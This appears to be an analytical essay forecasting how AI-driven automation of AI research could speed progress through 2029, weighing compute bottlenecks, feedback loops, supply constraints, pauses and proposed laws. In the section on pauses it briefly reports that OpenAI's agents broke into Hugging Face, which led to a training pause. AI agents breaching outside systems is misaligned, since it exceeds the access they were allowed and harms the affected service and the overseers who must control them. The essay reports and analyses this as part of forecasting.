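|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4 |
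| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2 | 8.6 | Impossible |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | Impossible |

Surveys and code counts suggest a labor uplift of 2 to 4, which fits a multiplier of 1.4. It fits a multiplier of 2 only if labor matters more than compute, or if something else, such as extra chips, caused part of the speedup.

Cotra's estimate for today is even higher, roughly 10, because uplift has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace as ideas get harder to find. Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

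The uplift required rises very quickly. Suppose staff and experiment compute each triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. With equal weights, keeping algorithms improving at 2.5 times their old pace would require labor uplift to double every two and a half months, or grow 27-fold in a year. Uplift seems very unlikely to have grown that much between October 2025 and October 2026. AI alone probably didn't sustain even a doubled pace for the whole year, which fits METR's view that AI became the main cause only later. A multiplier of 1.4 is much easier to sustain, because uplift has to double only about every six months.

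### Which bottlenecks the doubling rules out

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. Some economists have held that faster growth in labor would barely speed up progress unless compute also grew faster. Davidson thinks labor growth did accelerate at Anthropic while compute growth did not, and progress still roughly doubled.

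The table supports this only for someone who credits AI with most of the doubling. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, so even unlimited labor could not produce a multiplier of 1.7. But a multiplier of 1.4 would need a labor uplift of only 4, so someone who thinks AI caused half of the doubling can still believe in a severe compute bottleneck.

Davidson always considered later bottlenecks more plausible, and the doubling is little evidence against them. At an elasticity of 0.83, research effort has a ceiling of 32 times its normal level. Ten times the labor would raise it to 2.8 times normal, compared with 3.2 times if there were no ceiling, and that difference is too small to detect in the data from 2026.

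Bottlenecks can also appear because AI is better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents learn to run one of them with a hundredth of the compute. Total compute use falls by nearly half, and further improvements to that process hardly matter. Some parts of training also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking improvements takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures.

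### Why estimates of the elasticity conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers from how AI companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys many more chips per researcher if it can easily replace one with the other, but barely changes the mix if it needs them in fixed proportions. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

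The estimated elasticity is 2.58 with one definition of compute and −0.10 with another. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the −0.10 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that AI labor could speed up research without limit, while an elasticity of zero would mean that it could not speed up research at all unless the company also ran more experiments.

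The estimate of 2.58 comes from counting raw computing power. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, companies bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The estimate near zero comes from counting experiments nearly as large as the company's best models. Those experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than chip prices fell. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models use 1,000 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that their researchers needed such experiments.

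Better algorithms don't remove a shortage of full-size experiments. They reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they also let a company train a more capable model with the same chips, and the company then wants to test ideas on models that capable. Better extrapolation from small experiments would ease the shortage. If AI could predict full-size results from experiments a tenth as large as people need today, a company could run ten times as many useful tests.

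The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on research compute, so they assumed that every company always uses a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the estimate near zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later, very different estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

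The elasticity of substitution between research labor and raw compute is unlikely to be very low. Compute per researcher has grown enormously since 2014, so if the two were poor substitutes, the shortage of labor should have made additional chips nearly useless by now. This argument is weaker for full-size experiments, because the number per researcher has probably changed much less.

Researchers also may not need ever larger experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. An elasticity somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable guess, which allows a large speedup from the labor uplifts that companies might reach soon, but smaller and smaller gains from further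 increases.

### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Research could also depend on chips because some algorithms are useful only in large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treated efficiency gains as largely independent of scale, since its data suggested that scale made little difference. It estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

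Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the effect of particular improvements by training small models with and without them. Most improvements helped by less than a factor of two, and together they helped by less than a factor of ten. The large gains came from two changes that help more as training runs grow: replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and better balancing model size and training data.

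In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain at the scale of large models in 2023. The two changes together explain 88% of the gains they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the smallest scales, total algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold.

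If future breakthroughs are similar, agents might miss them in small tests and would have to wait for larger training runs to benefit from any they found. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by training compute. If algorithms had already reached that level, making researchers ten times faster would add nothing until the company had more chips.

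There are good reasons not to treat this extreme case as a forecast. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 models is very long, and it depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled. The work also leaves out reinforcement learning. Researchers may have found so many algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for ways to improve small runs.

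*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scale-dependent algorithms matter most for an explosion without much additional compute. Training compute will almost certainly keep growing between now and 2029, so these algorithms would limit how far software can get ahead of hardware but would not stop progress. Davidson also considers METR's failure to find a coming bottleneck at Anthropic some evidence that this limit isn't close.

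### The wait for each new model

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose each generation of models takes five months of research and then three months of training. If research goes ten times faster, a generation takes 3.5 months instead of eight, so new models arrive 2.3 times as often. Even if research were instant, they would arrive only 2.7 times as often.

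Companies do research on the next model while the current one trains. Faster researchers can put more improvements into each run even if runs don't get shorter, so training time need not reduce the initial speedup much. But training time does slow the compounding, because agents improve only when the company finishes a better model.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case where AI shortens these rounds until they reach some minimum length, so progress accelerates for a while and then settles at a faster steady rate. Suppose every round doubles a model's capability. Shortening rounds from eight months to four raises growth from 2.8-fold a year to 8-fold a year. If rounds can't get any shorter than that, growth stays at 8-fold a year.

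Companies can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and by using more efficient algorithms to reach a given capability sooner. Some delays are harder to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Faster coding doesn't shorten that delay much.

### When progress can feed on itself

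The standard model of compounding comes from research on economic growth. If $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, its growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

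Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and it rises only if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio $r$ is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. At $r = 0.5$, doubling the effort makes algorithms 1.41 times as efficient. That adds 41% to the AI workforce, but another equal improvement would require doubling the effort again, so progress slows down. At $r = 1.4$, each doubling of effort makes algorithms 2.6 times as efficient, and progress accelerates.

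Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research effort. Forethought concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that Forethought's work put $r$ between 1 and 4 and compares this range with other published estimates.

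| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the compute needed to run them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, training (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Chan and colleagues show how quickly progress could accelerate if $r$ is well above 1. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months, counted from the point when AI has automated all the research.

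A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means doubling the research effort more than doubles the rate of progress. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months, which is slower but doesn't change the conclusion much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that algorithms can still become more efficient by 6 to 16 factors of ten, so they would be unlikely to reach that limit before progress is ten times faster.

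Experiment compute makes a bigger difference. If labor has weight $w$ in a Cobb-Douglas function and chips are fixed, the condition becomes $w\,r > 1$. With equal weights, $r$ must be above 2, which is higher than every central estimate in the table. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses data from AI companies and finds that including compute cuts the effective return to roughly a third, which puts it below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find. If ideas did get easier to find, progress would accelerate even with a constant human staff, which they find implausible.

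AI systems that do research can also get smarter, which a count of copies doesn't measure. Even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work each chip can do. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks that people still do limit progress if only efficiency improves, and companies spread the same AI labor over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

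Tadepalli ran a simulation with many plausible values for the inputs, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the runs. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not a probability. The simulation also leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute, so 49% is probably too high. In 80% of the runs, efficiency was the tighter constraint.

### How strong the loop is now

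AI hasn't automated all of research, so for the next few years the strength of the partial loop matters more. Davidson divides it into three stages:

- A higher ECI score provides more research labor.
- More labor produces more total research effort, depending on how much experiment compute limits it.
- More research effort raises the ECI score again.

After METR's report, Davidson thought the link from capability to labor was much stronger than before. The link from labor to research effort also seemed stronger, although compute could still become a bottleneck. The link from effort back to capability seemed a little stronger. People who doubt that AI caused the speedup should raise their estimate of that last link more, because if they are right, progress must have become easier for some other reason.

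Cunningham and colleagues multiply the links together. A tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. If $r$ is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those 15 points raise research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in output after a rise of 16 points, from which Cunningham and colleagues estimated a gain of 9% per point. They considered even 9% too high, but they wrote before METR's report.

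We can roughly update their calculation. If Anthropic's pace nearly doubled, its models gained about 26 points between October 2025 and October 2026. For the table, we assume that labor uplift started that year at 1.2 and that labor and experiment compute matter equally. At a loop strength of 0.2, each gain leads to another one-fifth as large, and the acceleration becomes self-sustaining at a strength of 1. For a strength $\ell$ below 1, the lasting progress multiplier is $1/(1-\ell)$ if staff and compute keep growing at their old rates.

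| Labor uplift in October 2026 | Labor gained per ECI point | Loop strength if r is 1 | Loop strength if r is 1.9 | Lasting progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 4% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 10 | About 8% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.4 to 2.0 |

The pace of AI progress can stay doubled with a feedback loop only half as strong as an explosion requires, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that an explosion has begun. Even a loop that strong depends on both Cotra's high estimate of uplift and the highest central estimate of $r$. With an uplift of 3, part of the recent speedup would fade unless the loop gets stronger or companies add chips faster.

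The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Small changes matter more as the loop's strength approaches 1. An increase in strength from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the lasting multiplier from 1.25 to 2, while an increase from 0.5 to 0.8 raises it from 2 to 5. This partly explains why Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree so much about an intelligence explosion while looking at the same evidence.

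Davidson is still unsure whether compounding will happen and is less confident that it will than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without compounding, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Experiments that would settle it

An AI company could measure the elasticity by giving similar teams very different amounts of compute. Cutting a team's experiment compute to a tenth should reduce its progress to 32% of normal if the elasticity is 1 and to 18% if it is 0.5. A smaller change would be less informative. Doubling a team's labor, for example, should multiply its progress by 1.41 if the elasticity is 1 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5, and luck could easily hide that gap. The company would need to run the experiment with many teams and test their ideas in large models afterward.

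As a cheaper version, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running agents, which would show how much weight to give labor.

A company could test how much its algorithms depend on scale by training models of several sizes with its algorithms from 2024 and from 2026. If the newer algorithms need a tenth of the compute at every size, faster research will lead to faster progress even without more chips. If they need a third of the compute in small runs but a thirtieth in large ones, further progress depends on training compute continuing to grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also recommends that companies report how long each round of improvement takes, which would show whether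 training is slowing the rounds down.

The rate at which the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of ability is falling may be the most useful single number for judging whether AI progress will become self-sustaining. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Progress became self-sustaining in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. AI companies could measure the rate every few months by recording how much computing power their newest models need to complete a fixed set of research tasks.

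## Three scenarios to the end of 2029

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three ways AI development could go. In the first, capabilities no longer improve quickly, but people use today's AI more widely. In the second, AI does most of the research, but people still set its direction and judge the results. In the third, AI designs and builds its own successors. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and the third plausible, and thinks current evidence points toward the second.

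Progress could stall for two reasons. More data and computing power may not give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case AI companies would need a new idea as important as the transformer. Or the world may not have enough chips, electricity or network capacity. In the third scenario, people mostly oversee and verify the work, and computing power alone sets the pace. Anthropic is least certain about whether AI would stay safe in that scenario, because small flaws in one model could grow as it builds the next.

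### From three futures to three multipliers

Anthropic doesn't give progress multipliers for these futures, so the numbers here are our own. We assume the multiplier stays between 1 and 2 in the first scenario, settles between 2 and 4 in the second, and keeps rising past 4 in the third.

Anthropic's examples of company sizes give similar ranges. If AI stopped improving, 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000 as today's models became more widely used. In Anthropic's second future, they could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If speed grows with the square root of headcount, as the AI Futures Project assumes for coding, these examples give labor uplifts of about 3, 10 and 32, which convert to overall progress multipliers of about 1.5, 2.4 and 4.1. The close match is partly luck, because Anthropic chose round numbers and was describing companies in general.

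With a multiplier of 2, the three years to the end of 2029 would bring six years of progress at the earlier pace, roughly the progress from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to today's agents. A multiplier of 1.4 would bring about four years of progress, and a multiplier of 4 would bring twelve. If the multiplier started at 2 and doubled every year, it would reach 16 by the end of 2029, and the three years would bring about 20 years of progress.

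METR's estimate of a doubled pace puts Anthropic on the boundary between the first two scenarios. The first scenario could therefore happen even if AI keeps helping researchers, as long as the pace stops rising or falls back as ideas get harder to find. METR saw no limit that would cause this in the coming year, so a stall would have to come from a limit it missed or one that appears after late 2027.

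### What each scenario requires

The table assumes that better algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress, that labor and experiment compute matter equally, and that experiment compute continues its past trend. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1 unless the table gives a different value.

| | Progress stalls | People direct automated research | AI builds its successors |
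|---|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | Rises past 4 |
| Labor uplift | Up to 6 | 6 to 30 | Above 30 and growing |
| Success on three-hour tasks | Below about 95% | 95% with 20 minutes of human attention, up to 99% with 4 minutes | Above 99%, with AI checking most results |
| Agent use per researcher per day, at $40 an hour | Up to $12,000 | $12,000 to $290,000 | More than $290,000, unless agents become faster or cheaper |
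| Minimum elasticity between labor and compute | None | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Near or above 1 |
| Main bottleneck | Judgment that AI lacks, or a shortage of chips or power | People's time for choosing research and judging results | Chips for experiments and training |
| Signs by mid-2027 | OpenAI's agents finish 60% or less of tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic's capability index rises less than 14 points in six months. | Agents finish 70% to 80%. The index rises 14 to 27 points. | Agents finish over 90%. The index rises by more in each half-year than in the one before. |
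| Signs by the end of 2028 | Success levels off below 90%. Research staff still grow along with computing power. | Agents finish 95% or more. A company would give up its human coders before its agents, but people still choose the research. | A company would choose AI over its best researchers. People mostly oversee and verify. |

Researchers at leading companies now probably have a labor uplift of 2 to 4, so the second scenario needs either much better agents or more chips. If experiment compute were twice the old trend, a labor uplift of about 3 would be enough for a multiplier of 2. This is one way Anthropic could have doubled its pace without the very high uplift that Cotra infers.

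Anthropic suggests that setting directions is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which helps to show where the second scenario would end. If directing research took 9% of researchers' time before AI, and AI can't make that part any faster, labor uplift can't exceed 11 and the progress multiplier can't exceed about 2.6. If it took 3%, the multiplier can't exceed about 4.2. For the multiplier to go far beyond 4, AI has to take over most of the direction as well.

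The success rates come from treating research as a series of three-hour tasks that people delegate to agents. For a speedup of 6, a researcher can spend only about 29 minutes on each task, including the time to redo failures. At a 95% success rate, redoing failures takes an average of 9 minutes per task, which leaves 20 minutes for giving instructions and checking the work. For a speedup of 30, the researcher can spend only 6 minutes on each task, including redoing failures. If agents instead took on 30-hour tasks that each needed an hour of attention, a lower success rate of 87% would be enough for a speedup of 6.

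The cost of agents rises steeply with the labor uplift, because adding workers helps less than making them faster. If an agent-hour is worth an hour of an employee's time, an uplift of 6 takes about 38 agent workdays per researcher per day, nearly seven times what OpenAI's researchers used in October. For a company with a thousand researchers, that would cost about $3 billion a year, and an uplift of 30 would cost $73 billion. If agent work keeps getting 1.8 times cheaper each year, the cost of an uplift of 30 falls to about $12.5 billion after three years, which is still nearly a third of a $40 billion compute budget. Reaching the upper end of the second scenario therefore probably requires agents that work faster or better, as well as more of them.

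The elasticities in the table are minimums that assume unlimited labor. At an elasticity of 0.5, only the first scenario is possible unless experiment compute also grows faster. At 0.83, a multiplier of 4 is possible but requires a labor uplift of about 75 instead of 30.

The second scenario also requires the strength of the feedback loop to stay within a narrow range, but the loop is probably getting stronger. For the multiplier to stay between 2 and 4 for years, some bottleneck has to tighten about as fast as agents improve. Human direction or experiment compute could plausibly be that bottleneck, but the second scenario may instead be a stage on the way to the third.

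### Telling the scenarios apart

A multiplier that starts 2027 at 2 and doubles every year would be about 2.8 by the middle of the year, well within the second scenario's range, and would pass 4 only at the end of the year. The change in the multiplier from one half-year to the next is therefore more informative than its level. Clear evidence of the third scenario may come only a few months before the multiplier leaves the second scenario's range.

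If agents' odds of success at OpenAI keep growing as they did between March and October, by mid-2027 agents will finish 70% to 75% of tasks lasting two to eight hours, which fits the second scenario. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data predicts faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, it predicts that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

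These measurements need to use ordinary research tasks, because agents could do astonishing work on easily checked problems in all three scenarios. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times, and possibly more than 100 times, longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On random internal tasks at AI companies, they are a third to half as long as on METR's. The gap at OpenAI looked even larger.

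Another useful sign is how much researchers would give up to keep their agents. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to use its best AI rather than GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. He calculates that this implies a labor uplift of only about 1.3 and a progress multiplier of 1.10 to 1.12, well within the first scenario. The uplift over having no AI must be higher, because the survey compared the best AI with an older model. Under the same formula, researchers in the second scenario should be willing to give up about 89% of their experiment compute rather than lose AI altogether.

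Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which has recently caught up on benchmarks with its Gemini Carbon and Neon models. Google DeepMind's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If a company with weaker internal agents can catch up, agents may not yet matter much to who leads. But Google also has a lot of computing power, so this is only mild evidence for the first scenario.

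Company accounts would help show which scenario is happening without relying on benchmarks. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. In the first scenario, companies should still want many more researchers as their computing power grows. In the second, headcount could level off while researchers spend most of their time choosing projects and reviewing results. If a company's research sped up while its research staff shrank, that would be a sign of the third.

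### Chips and memory

A chip shortage would slow progress mainly by limiting experiments. If training compute doubled every year instead of growing about 4.5-fold, and experiment compute doubled instead of tripling, a company that would otherwise have a multiplier of 2 after two years would have about 1.3. A company that would otherwise have a multiplier of 4 would have 2.6. A shortage that bad would turn the second scenario into the first and could keep the third within the range of the second.

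In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it would be 36 times as large in three years. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, four- to fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the largest runs' share of the world's capacity would rise about 2.5-fold by the end of 2029. Growth in training compute will probably slow at some point, even if chip supply keeps growing at the same rate.

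AI hardware supply may be tightest in 2027. *AI瓶颈大辩论*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, describes a September debate between two technology analysts, Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg. Both agree that suppliers began their largest expansion only after receiving long-term orders in late 2025 and early 2026. Chip factories and advanced packaging lines take 24 to 36 months to build, so the new capacity will arrive in 2028 at the earliest. Until then, the scarcest component limits how many AI systems anyone can ship, and a surplus of processors can't make up for missing memory.

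Bajarin expects chip demand to exceed supply by 5% to 10% in 2028. Goldberg expects a glut, partly because customers order the same chips from several suppliers during a shortage and cancel the extra orders once deliveries speed up. A glut would hurt chipmakers but help AI research, since each dollar would buy more experiments. It would help less if it happened because AI companies ran out of money.

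High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, is a particular problem. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that its price will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). If memory made up a fifth of the cost of an AI server, that increase would make the server 24% more expensive, and the same budget would buy about 20% fewer servers. The physical shortage may matter more than the price. HBM uses three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary memory, and the production lines that stack its chips are growing slowly.

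Forecasters disagree about whether the memory shortage will ease in 2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that it could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*, 2026). The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with growth through 2028 and a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, 2026). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity after the shortage.

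A leading AI company can partly protect its research from a shortage by reassigning chips that serve customers. Judging by Anthropic's 2025 budget, moving half of the computing power that runs its models to research would give research about a third more computing power. Under the formula used for the table, a third more computing power for experiments makes algorithms improve about 15% faster. But the company would lose a lot of revenue, so it could do this for a few months if a breakthrough seemed close, and hardly for three years. A shortage in 2027 is therefore a bigger threat to steady progress in the second scenario than to a short push toward the third.

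### Electricity and financing

Electricity may start to limit computing power just as chips become easier to get. DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026) reports that AI server suppliers remain confident about demand in 2027 but expect pressure from power shortages and regulation to show in 2028. If electricity replaces memory as the scarcest input, computing power could grow slowly throughout the period, even though each shortage is temporary. Power shortages mostly hold back new data centers rather than existing ones, so they would do more to limit the second and third scenarios in 2028 and 2029 than to prevent an acceleration in 2027.

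Money is another possible limit. AI shares fell sharply in fall 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that the Nasdaq had its worst day in a year on November 5, as investors worried about how companies would finance data centers and whether the spending would pay off. At the end of that month, DIGITIMES still put cloud companies' expected 2027 capital spending at about $1.17 trillion.

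Anthropic also sold about $81 billion of shares two weeks after that fall, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If all of it went to the company, it would cover about two years of computing at the third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter. A financing squeeze therefore seems unlikely to change much in 2027. It would matter more in 2028 and 2029, when companies need to pay for the next round of data centers.

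Financing could also make a stall worse. If models improve more slowly than investors hope, companies will find it harder to raise money for chips, which would slow progress further. The second scenario is less exposed to this risk because steadily better AI should bring in revenue, but it still needs several more years of heavy spending. The third is least exposed if it begins in 2027, since it could start on chips that companies already have or have ordered.

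### Withheld models and pauses

A company may also hold back a model because it is unsafe. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model.

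Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company's own staff may still use it. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would reduce revenue and eventually the money for chips, but it could free computing power for experiments in the short run. The public might then see slow progress while the company was in the second or third scenario.

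Pausing internal training or use of AI would slow research directly. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pauses would affect the third scenario most, because it requires a company to trust AI with decisions that people can't fully check.

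A pause also prevents more progress when progress is fast. Six months without any development would prevent one year of progress at the old pace if the multiplier is 2, and two years if it is 4. If development then resumed at the same pace, every later milestone would arrive six months late. A pause before AI could do research unaided would give people more time to prepare than the same pause afterward, when the next dangerous model might be only weeks away.

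Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. Google DeepMind's return to the frontier makes an agreement harder, because at least three American companies would now have to join. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. An agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

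### Proposed laws

Governments could force a slowdown, but the leading proposals in the US Congress would mostly take effect too late to stop a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three of these proposals, none of which is law. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That could delay revenue, but a rule that applies only to releases would let internal research continue.

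A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (Reason, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*). If it became law and the government enforced it, it would rule out the second and third scenarios in the United States. Companies in other countries could continue, though with fewer of the best chips and models.

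Lawmakers could also limit experiment compute, and Tadepalli thinks his analysis of Anthropic supports doing so. Under the formula he uses, halving a company's experiment compute slows its software progress by about 27%. A multiplier of 2 would fall to about 1.6. The limit would work better if labor and compute are poor substitutes, because more agents then couldn't make up for the missing chips. It would work less well if AI learned to get the same information from smaller experiments.

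### Published probabilities

The published probabilities nearly all concern events that belong to the third scenario.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
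| Jack Clark | Recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% |

The shortest forecasts, by Lifland and colleagues, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who thinks a pause or a strict law is possible should therefore give early automation a lower overall probability than these forecasts do. Mowshowitz likewise says that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines in his own forecast.

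The events in the table also don't match the multipliers exactly. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the gains don't compound. A company could then prefer AI to all of its researchers and stay within the range we gave the second scenario. A forecaster can therefore assign a higher probability to a Superhuman AI Researcher than to a multiplier above 4.

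Slower versions of the third scenario would also fit before the end of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is before accounting for slower growth in training compute and staff.

None of these forecasters has published separate probabilities for the first two scenarios. Erdil's 20% leaves about 80% for everything else, including a stall, years of research under human direction, and an explosion that begins in 2029. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but gives no probability. Todd, who argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, found that even his own projections for the end of 2026 had been too slow. That is a reason to take the faster scenarios seriously, but his comparison covered only 18 months, before most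 of the limits on chips, power and money had been tested.
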